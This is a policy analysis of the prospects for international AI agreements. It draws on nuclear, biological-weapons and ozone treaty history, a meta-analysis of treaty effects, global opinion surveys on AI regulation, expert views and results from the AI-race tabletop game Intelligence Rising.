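Worldwide bodies came later. In 1996 the UN General Assembly adopted a treaty banning all nuclear tests. It is still not in force because nine of the states that must ratify it have not done so, but its organisation in Vienna already runs some 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six North Korean tests. Small countries can use its data instead of relying on what the United States or Russia tells them.

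The Non-Proliferation Treaty began at the UN, where Ireland promoted the idea from 1958, and succeeded when the two superpowers took it up. In 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and China's first test in 1964 made this seem more likely. The Soviet Union would not agree to a treaty while the United States was considering a NATO nuclear force that included West Germany. After the United States dropped that proposal, the two governments presented identical drafts in August 1967, during the Vietnam War. States without nuclear weapons then obtained the promise of disarmament and regular reviews. Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia seven weeks after the signing in July 1968, which delayed American ratification but did not prevent it.

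*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of research that draws lessons for AI from nuclear history, describes one explanation for the treaty's success, by Boudreaux and colleagues. By the 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, and both gained from keeping nuclear weapons away from everyone else. In 1946, by contrast, the Soviet Union saw the American plan as a way to preserve American dominance. A proposal to freeze AI development while the United States leads could look the same to China.

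The treaty assigned inspections to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already existed. At first, its inspectors concentrated on sites that governments had declared. In 1991 they found that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had hidden a weapons programme. In 1997 the agency's members adopted an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The treaty is probably part of the reason, but so are American promises to defend allies, which made it safer for countries such as Japan and West Germany to do without nuclear weapons of their own.

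### The Biological Weapons Convention

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for a treaty. His advisers saw little military use for these weapons in a country that had nuclear ones, and thought biological weapons might give poorer states a cheap means of mass killing. Britain had already proposed a treaty covering biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union first insisted on banning chemical weapons at the same time, but dropped this demand in 1971. The two superpowers submitted matching drafts, the General Assembly endorsed the result, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Relations between the two countries were improving, and they agreed on their first limits on nuclear missiles the next month.

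A party to the Biological Weapons Convention that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Within about two years of signing, the Soviet government had expanded its weapons programme and put much of it under Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to develop civilian medicines. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced suspicions but could not prove them. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the convention came into force.

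With the repeated-game payoffs above, retaliation delayed by 17 rounds would deter cheating only if a government valued next year at least 96% as much as this one. Without inspections, it was also hard for a government to prove that it was behaving honestly. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, said he had believed the United States was secretly continuing its own programme until he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991.

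The convention's members later agreed to submit annual declarations about laboratories and created a small support office, but neither measure can establish whether a declaration is true. A legal right to inspect might not have been enough either. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a party to demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that none has ever taken place.

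### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most spray cans containing CFCs in 1978. Britain and France, which had large producers, resisted international limits. A framework treaty in March 1985 set no limits. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits in 1986. It expected stricter American rules anyway and could hope to sell substitutes.

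The UN Environment Programme convened the talks on CFCs and led them from the beginning, although the United States pushed hardest for cuts. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed a protocol in Montreal to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The Soviet Union obtained an exception for factories already in its five-year plan.

Members of the Montreal Protocol report what they produce and trade, and scientists measure the gases in the air. Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries that stay out, which takes away much of the advantage of not joining. In 1990 they created a fund to pay poorer countries' costs, and China and India joined soon afterwards. Members can also tighten limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote, without each country having to ratify the change. They used this rule to turn a planned 50% cut in CFCs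 into a complete phase-out. An AI agreement could use a similar rule to update its technical limits.

The Montreal Protocol has eliminated 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*, an article by the environmental news site Earth.Org. Its checks have also worked. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell after the Chinese government acted.

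*The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* reports that some scholars call the ozone problem "benign" for the European Community, meaning that its members' interests were close enough to reach their targets quickly. The problem did not look benign in 1985, when British and French producers expected to lose business. Substitutes and the fund brought the members' interests closer. No comparable substitute exists for the economic and military advantages that governments expect from advanced AI.

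### What 224 studies found

A few famous cases cannot show how treaties usually perform. In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published a synthesis of quantitative research on treaties' effects. Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that they screened about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, of which about 82 gave enough detail for their results to be combined.

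*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no clear difference. Treaties negotiated in smaller forums tended to do better.

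The studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and pollution, so the researchers converted each result to a Z-statistic, usually the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). For example, if one study finds that a treaty reduced child labour by 4 percentage points with a standard error of 2, and another finds that a treaty reduced emissions by 10% with a standard error of 10, their Z-statistics are 2 and 1, which can be averaged. The researchers then tested whether results differed between treaties with and without features such as enforcement.

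One drawback is that a Z-statistic depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. With four times as many observations, the child labour study's standard error would fall to about 1 and its Z-statistic would rise to 4, even though the treaty had helped no more children. In their plan for the review, Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016) proposed dividing each effect by the spread of the outcome instead, which avoids this problem (*International law's effects on health and its social determinants*). They also said they would be "liberal" about combining different treaties and outcomes, and would examine the variation afterwards. An average across such a mix can describe treaties in general, but it is a poor forecast of the effect of any single treaty.

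The underlying studies have weaknesses too, because nobody can assign treaties to countries at random. A government may join a treaty it would have obeyed anyway, which makes the treaty look effective, or join because its problem is getting worse, which makes the treaty look harmful. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that treaties can attract willing states and still change their behaviour. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, warn that two unrelated trends can look like cause and effect. According to *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017), human rights monitors have become stricter over time, which hides real improvements. Stricter monitoring could explain part of the synthesis's most surprising result, that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices, but it less obviously explains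 the increase in child labour.

The synthesis is therefore better evidence that treaties can't be assumed to work than that any particular treaty will fail. Its evidence for enforcement is weaker than the summary suggests, because governments may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. It also counts only the enforcement written into a treaty. The Partial Test Ban contains no sanctions, but each superpower knew that the other could resume atmospheric tests if it broke the ban. Monitoring may have little effect in the average treaty because nobody responds to violations, but may still be essential between two rivals who would respond.

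### How closely AI resembles these technologies

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history to advise on AI. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is software, changes quickly and comes mainly from private companies. She replies that history can be useful without providing a model to copy, since it also shows what is unlikely to work. The other cases help here, because AI shares some features with each technology:

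| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | CFCs | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main developers | Governments | Governments | Companies | Companies |
| What outsiders can detect | Tests, missile silos, large plants | Very little | Gases in the air | Large data centres, but not what they compute |
| Main obstacle to copying | Scarce nuclear material | Skill, since organisms multiply | Need for a factory | Little, once someone has released a trained model |
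| Commercial value | Large for power stations, none for bombs | None for weapons, but medicine uses similar equipment | Modest, with substitutes | Very large |

Private ownership is the easiest difference to overcome. The Montreal Protocol bound governments, which then regulated their companies, and an AI agreement could work the same way. But DuPont could replace CFCs with other chemicals, while an AI company that stopped training larger models might lose its main source of future income. It would have a much stronger reason to lobby against a limit or evade it.

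Copying is a more serious problem. Soviet spies obtained many of the Manhattan Project's ideas, but the Soviet Union still needed uranium and enormous plants. Training AI similarly depends on advanced chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Baker's argument that, with preparation, verification would become no harder than what nuclear arms control "successfully managed". It also notes that chips, unlike nuclear material, give off no radiation for border guards to detect. Even if inspectors found every chip, they would have trouble judging what an AI system could do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can confirm, whereas no equivalent test can yet detect a dangerous AI system before it does harm.

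Training an advanced system resembles making nuclear material because it needs large, visible facilities. Running a stolen or published model is closer to biology because it can be done in an ordinary building. The nuclear precedents therefore give some hope that limits on training can work, but the Soviet biological programme is a reason to doubt limits on what people do with models they already have.

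Sceptics can also argue that the Cold War weapons agreements, like most of the agreements that did well in 2025 and 2026, required little of the great powers. The Baruch Plan would have required them to give up the most powerful technology of its time, and it failed. Zaidi and Dafoe add that additional nuclear weapons are less useful once a country has enough to survive an attack and retaliate, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being valuable.

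The best counterexample is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, a class of weapon both had spent heavily to deploy, and let each other's inspectors into their bases. But relations were improving at the time, and each side still had thousands of other nuclear warheads. An optimist about AI could reply that an agreement need not cover the whole technology. A ban on one dangerous kind of training would leave companies free to sell most of their products, much as the Partial Test Ban still allowed underground testing. The reply fails if developers can reach the same dangerous abilities by a permitted route, as the superpowers did when they continued to develop warheads through underground tests.

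The slow pace of past agreements is a clearer reason to doubt the comparison with AI. Governments took 13 years to get from the first warning about CFCs to the Montreal Protocol, and five years to get from the opening of test ban talks to a treaty. Bombs worked on much the same principles in 1963 as in 1958, so the test ban negotiators were still discussing the same technology when they finished. AI might change so much during five years of talks that negotiators would have to define the dangerous systems again.

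## Opinion surveys, expert forecasts and crisis exercises

Public fear of radioactive fallout helped bring about the 1963 test ban. Fear of AI could similarly push governments towards an agreement if voters want one and trust the governments that would write it. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, people in most countries leaned towards international rules on AI, but Americans and Chinese did not. Specialists expect little from worldwide talks unless the United States and China cooperate. In simulated AI races, people playing those two governments rarely agree to slow down.

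### Whom people trust to regulate AI

For *How People Around the World View AI*, Pew Research Center surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and 3,605 Americans in March. Pew asked how much they trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country to regulate AI effectively. The table gives the percentage who had "a lot of" or "some" trust. The median is the figure for the middle country when all are ranked, and the country figures come from the full report (Pew Research Center, 2025).

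| Respondents in | Own country | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all countries | 55% | 53% | 37% | 27% |
| United States | 44% | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% |
| France | 47% | 47% | 21% | 17% |
| Japan | 41% | 43% | 41% | 7% |
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 58% | 54% | 64% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| Brazil | 36% | 26% | 35% | 32% |

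In most of the countries Pew surveyed, people trust the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, less to regulate AI well than they trust the European Union, which has a binding AI law but little computing power. This does not necessarily make a US-China agreement less likely, because Pew asked about each power regulating by itself, and verification is meant to let governments make agreements without trusting each other. The answers also closely follow people's general opinion of each power, so they may reflect its reputation more than views about AI. Pew did not survey people in China or ask about the UN, and its fieldwork ended more than a year before the American government cut allies off from Anthropic's newest models.

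Li's *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* used parallel surveys in the United States and China. Respondents in both countries trusted their own government most and the rival least, with the European Union, technology companies and research institutes in between. Chinese respondents may be reluctant to tell pollsters they distrust their government. People who supported international cooperation and thought AI was good for society trusted nearly everyone more, including the rival.

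Small differences in a question can change the result greatly. Pew found in March 2025 that 44% of Americans trusted the United States to regulate AI. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* puts American trust in the government to do so at 31% for the same year, the lowest of any country in its chart. In a 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 American adults, 67% distrusted government regulation of AI, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Asking about "the United States" is different from asking about "the government", so these figures don't establish that trust collapsed within a year. Republicans were also much more trusting than Democrats in 2025 (54% against 36%), so such questions partly measure approval of the president.

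Support for international cooperation in general is high. Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025) reports on a poll of 36,405 adults in 34 countries, most of whom wanted nations to work together on common threats even if this meant compromising on some national interests. Global Nation's *At its darkest hour, is internationalism back?* (2026) draws on an annual Ipsos poll of 22,000 people in 31 countries and finds that support rose in 2026 after several years of decline. One of the statements in that poll is that the respondent feels "more a citizen of the world" than of their own country, and people could agree with it but still oppose foreign inspectors. Global Nation also campaigns for cooperation. Still, both polls are evidence against a worldwide turn among voters towards putting sovereignty first.

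### Experiments that vary the terms

Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a tracker of published polls, puts average agreement with international AI governance at about 62% across ten countries. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing that countries should work together, so researchers can learn more by making them choose between proposals. In a conjoint experiment, each respondent sees pairs of proposals with randomly combined features and picks one from each pair. From thousands of these choices, researchers can work out how much each feature affects people's decisions.

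In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report an experiment they ran in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents judged nine pairs of proposals for governing AI, three each on its use in the workplace, in policing and in war. Each proposal aimed at either people's safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied at either the national or the international level.

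A safety aim raised the chance that people chose a proposal by 12 percentage points, and international rules raised it by about three. These figures slightly understate the preferences, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals set rules at the same level, so respondents could not choose between national and international rules. The same problem affected the other features. When the two proposals differed, the results imply that people chose the international one about 53% of the time and the one aimed at safety about 60% of the time. The public therefore leans only slightly towards international rules.

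Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international AI rules to national ones, but this preference was absent in the United States and China, where it would matter most. Americans had no clear preference, so the White House's rejection of global governance neither goes against nor responds to a clear public demand at home. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, although their government promotes a worldwide AI organisation. The preference for international rules was strongest for AI in war, which the UN General Assembly excluded from its scientific panel's work.

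Lundgren and Tallberg argue that policies that conflict with public preferences will meet more resistance. Their argument is convincing for safety, where the preference is large and fairly uniform, though it was not statistically significant in China. It is much less convincing for the choice between national and international rules, because few voters are likely to punish a government over a three-point difference. "International" could also mean a UN treaty, an agreement among allies or a voluntary standard, and a German who wants to share rules with France may not want to share them with China.

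Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, varied exactly these terms. They surveyed 45,135 adults in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024, and had them compare international agreements that differed in four ways:

| Term | Versions |
|---|---|
| Number of countries taking part | 40, 80, 120 or 160 out of 195 |
| Who leads the drafting | The UN, the EU, the United States, China, or India and Brazil |
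| Enforcement | Global, multilateral, domestic or none |
| Focus | User data, job losses, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons, or AI risk in general |

Respondents preferred agreements with many members, UN leadership and some means of enforcement. The models of environmental treaties suggest that this combination is hard to achieve, because agreements with many members tend to require little of them. The United States has also ruled out UN leadership, which respondents liked best. The experiment cannot show what people would think of an agreement between the United States and China alone, the kind those two governments have begun to discuss, because the smallest agreement it tested had 40 members.

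In their slides on these results, Gallego and colleagues also report that autonomous weapons and job losses came up most when they asked people directly what worried them about AI, but agreements to protect user data attracted the most support. They suggest that people may think governance works better for privacy. If so, greater fear of a danger will not automatically produce support for a treaty on it, because people would also have to believe that the treaty could work.

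Neither experiment mentioned the possible drawbacks of an agreement, such as slower medical research or a rival gaining the lead. Opinion could shift quickly once politicians started to argue about these drawbacks, just as Republican support for the Paris Agreement fell when President Trump withdrew from it.

### The consultation before the Geneva dialogue

The UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions before its July 2026 dialogue on AI. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with AI skills and infrastructure) first, while most other groups prioritized safety. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high, and more than 500 submissions called for the process to continue after July, IT-Online reports.

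The form explains part of the difference. The reply from the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich democracies, shows that the form listed seven themes with the instruction to "select at most 4 options". The rankings are therefore probably based on how many respondents ticked each theme. Suppose that of 100 governments, 80 tick capacity-building and 78 tick safety, and that of 100 campaign groups, 70 tick capacity-building and 85 tick safety. The two groups would rank the themes in opposite order, even though a large majority of each group ticked each theme. The safety option was also broad, since its wording, "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", covers anything from reliable chatbot answers to limits on the most dangerous systems.

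Participants in the consultation selected themselves, so it was not a survey, despite its size. Survey researchers choose whom to ask, ideally giving everyone in the population a known chance of selection, and can then estimate how far the sample may differ from the population. The UN's call was open to anyone who had heard of it and had time to answer by the deadline of 30 April (CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies opens call for input*). Organisations with staff who follow UN processes were more likely to respond, and those that expected nothing from the UN had little reason to. That alone could explain why so many respondents wanted the process to continue. More submissions would not have corrected this bias, because they would have come from the same kinds of people.

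Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, note that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. The large share from Asia and Africa is valuable in a debate that rich countries usually dominate. But because civil society sent the most suggestions, a total over all submissions would mostly reflect how many civil society groups wrote in. The governments' ranking is the most useful part, since governments would have to sign any agreement, but a government's reply to a UN form may differ from what it would accept in a negotiation.

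### What specialists expect

On 23 July 2026, the think tanks Brookings, in Washington, and CEPS, in Brussels, brought specialists together to assess the summer's AI meetings. Tanner and colleagues summarise the discussion without naming the speakers. Several viewed the Geneva dialogue favourably despite its shortcomings, while others found it abstract. They doubted that the General Assembly would achieve anything substantive in September unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues, such as incidents involving open-weight models or reports of AI risks to the financial system. They agreed that American engagement would improve the prospects of any multilateral forum. One speaker thought the UN could best serve by coordinating existing institutions instead of creating new frameworks.

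Later events have matched their doubts fairly well. The Security Council's meeting on AI that September was only a briefing, and the incident channel between the United States and China came out of the two countries' trade talks. But in July, scepticism about the UN was likely to prove right anyway, and because the remarks are anonymous, nobody can check how often these specialists have been right before.

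The group disagreed about when China's policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously. Some thought this would happen only once the policymakers saw evidence of artificial general intelligence, while others thought recent American releases and policies might already have begun to change their minds. This disagreement matters more for the prospects of an agreement than anything the group said about the UN, because in the models of an AI race, two governments that both fear losing control may each choose to pause without a treaty.

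The American think tank CFR surveyed 350 experts about AI and power up to 2035. Almost 70% believed that the leading AI laboratories would be the most powerful non-state actors by then, and 75% expected such actors to gain leverage over states. If they are right, governments may find it harder to make their companies comply with an agreement. However, these percentages show how many experts hold a view, not how likely the event is, and an expert who thinks something barely more likely than not counts the same as one who is certain.

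Neither group estimated the probability of a binding AI agreement, and any such forecast would depend heavily on its wording. Suppose forecasters had answered two questions in January 2026: whether the United States and China would announce an arrangement on AI risk by the end of the year, and whether a treaty between them limiting the training of AI systems would be in force by then. The incident channel arguably makes the answer to the first question yes, while the answer to the second is almost certainly no. A forecaster could consistently have given 60% to the first and 1% to the second, and a journalist could have reported either number as "the chance of an AI deal".

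### The game Intelligence Rising

In exercises, participants play the people who would have to make and keep an agreement. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the race to advanced AI. The sessions took place between September 2020 and July 2024. Usually eight to twelve people form four teams, two playing the American and Chinese governments and two playing companies such as Alphabet and Tencent.

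Each turn represents two years, in which a team takes up to two policy actions, such as passing a law, proposing a treaty or launching a cyberattack, and divides its research effort among AI projects. It can keep its choices secret. A facilitator then works out the combined results of all the teams' actions, rolling dice where the outcome is uncertain. The teams are racing to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, another dice roll determines whether it is safe.

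Only a few games produced an agreement to slow development or to build the most advanced AI jointly. After an agreement, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply or cheat, and made cheating easier if the parties had put little effort into verification. Usually at least one party with large research resources cheated. No team in any game delayed deploying its system out of concern for safety, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every session. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leading one to stop it from finishing.

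Cooperation usually required governments to step in, for example by taking over companies or forming partnerships with them. The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and then made a treaty with strong verification. Negotiations mostly failed if they began when the most advanced AI was almost ready. American elections that changed the party in power tended to disrupt earlier agreements. The facilitators came to believe that an agreement must guarantee the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments, whoever wins the race. Without that guarantee, the losing side may see the winner's system as a threat to its existence.

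Players may have cheated so often partly because they knew the game would end. In the repeated game, a state keeps its promises because it values future cooperation, but players who know that the session ends in ten minutes have no future cooperation to protect. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that defections often led to conflict in the closing minutes. Real governments do not know when the last round will come, but if they believed that the first country to build such a system would dominate all the others, they might treat its completion as the last round.

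The game also reflects the people who made it. The three facilitators helped design it, ran the sessions, judged the players' actions and wrote the paper. They filled in written reports for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from their memory. They deliberately made technical progress in the game fast, although they later found this pace closer to reality than they expected. Most players came from groups interested in AI, and nearly half of the sessions took place in Britain.

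One of the more surprising findings was that players in the role of the Chinese government usually behaved more predictably than those in the role of the American one, and took safety at least as seriously. This is mainly evidence of how Western players imagine China. The facilitators noticed that many players were less comfortable in Chinese roles. Sessions with former Chinese officials would be a much better test.

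The choice of teams matters even more for the question of who has to cooperate. The designers added other players in early versions, but found that those without advanced AI research, or direct authority over it, could do little and rarely changed the outcome. This may be realistic for a race to build the first such system. But a game with only two governments cannot show whether ten middle powers could force a company to accept a safety test, or whether the Netherlands could slow both sides by withholding the machines that make their chips.
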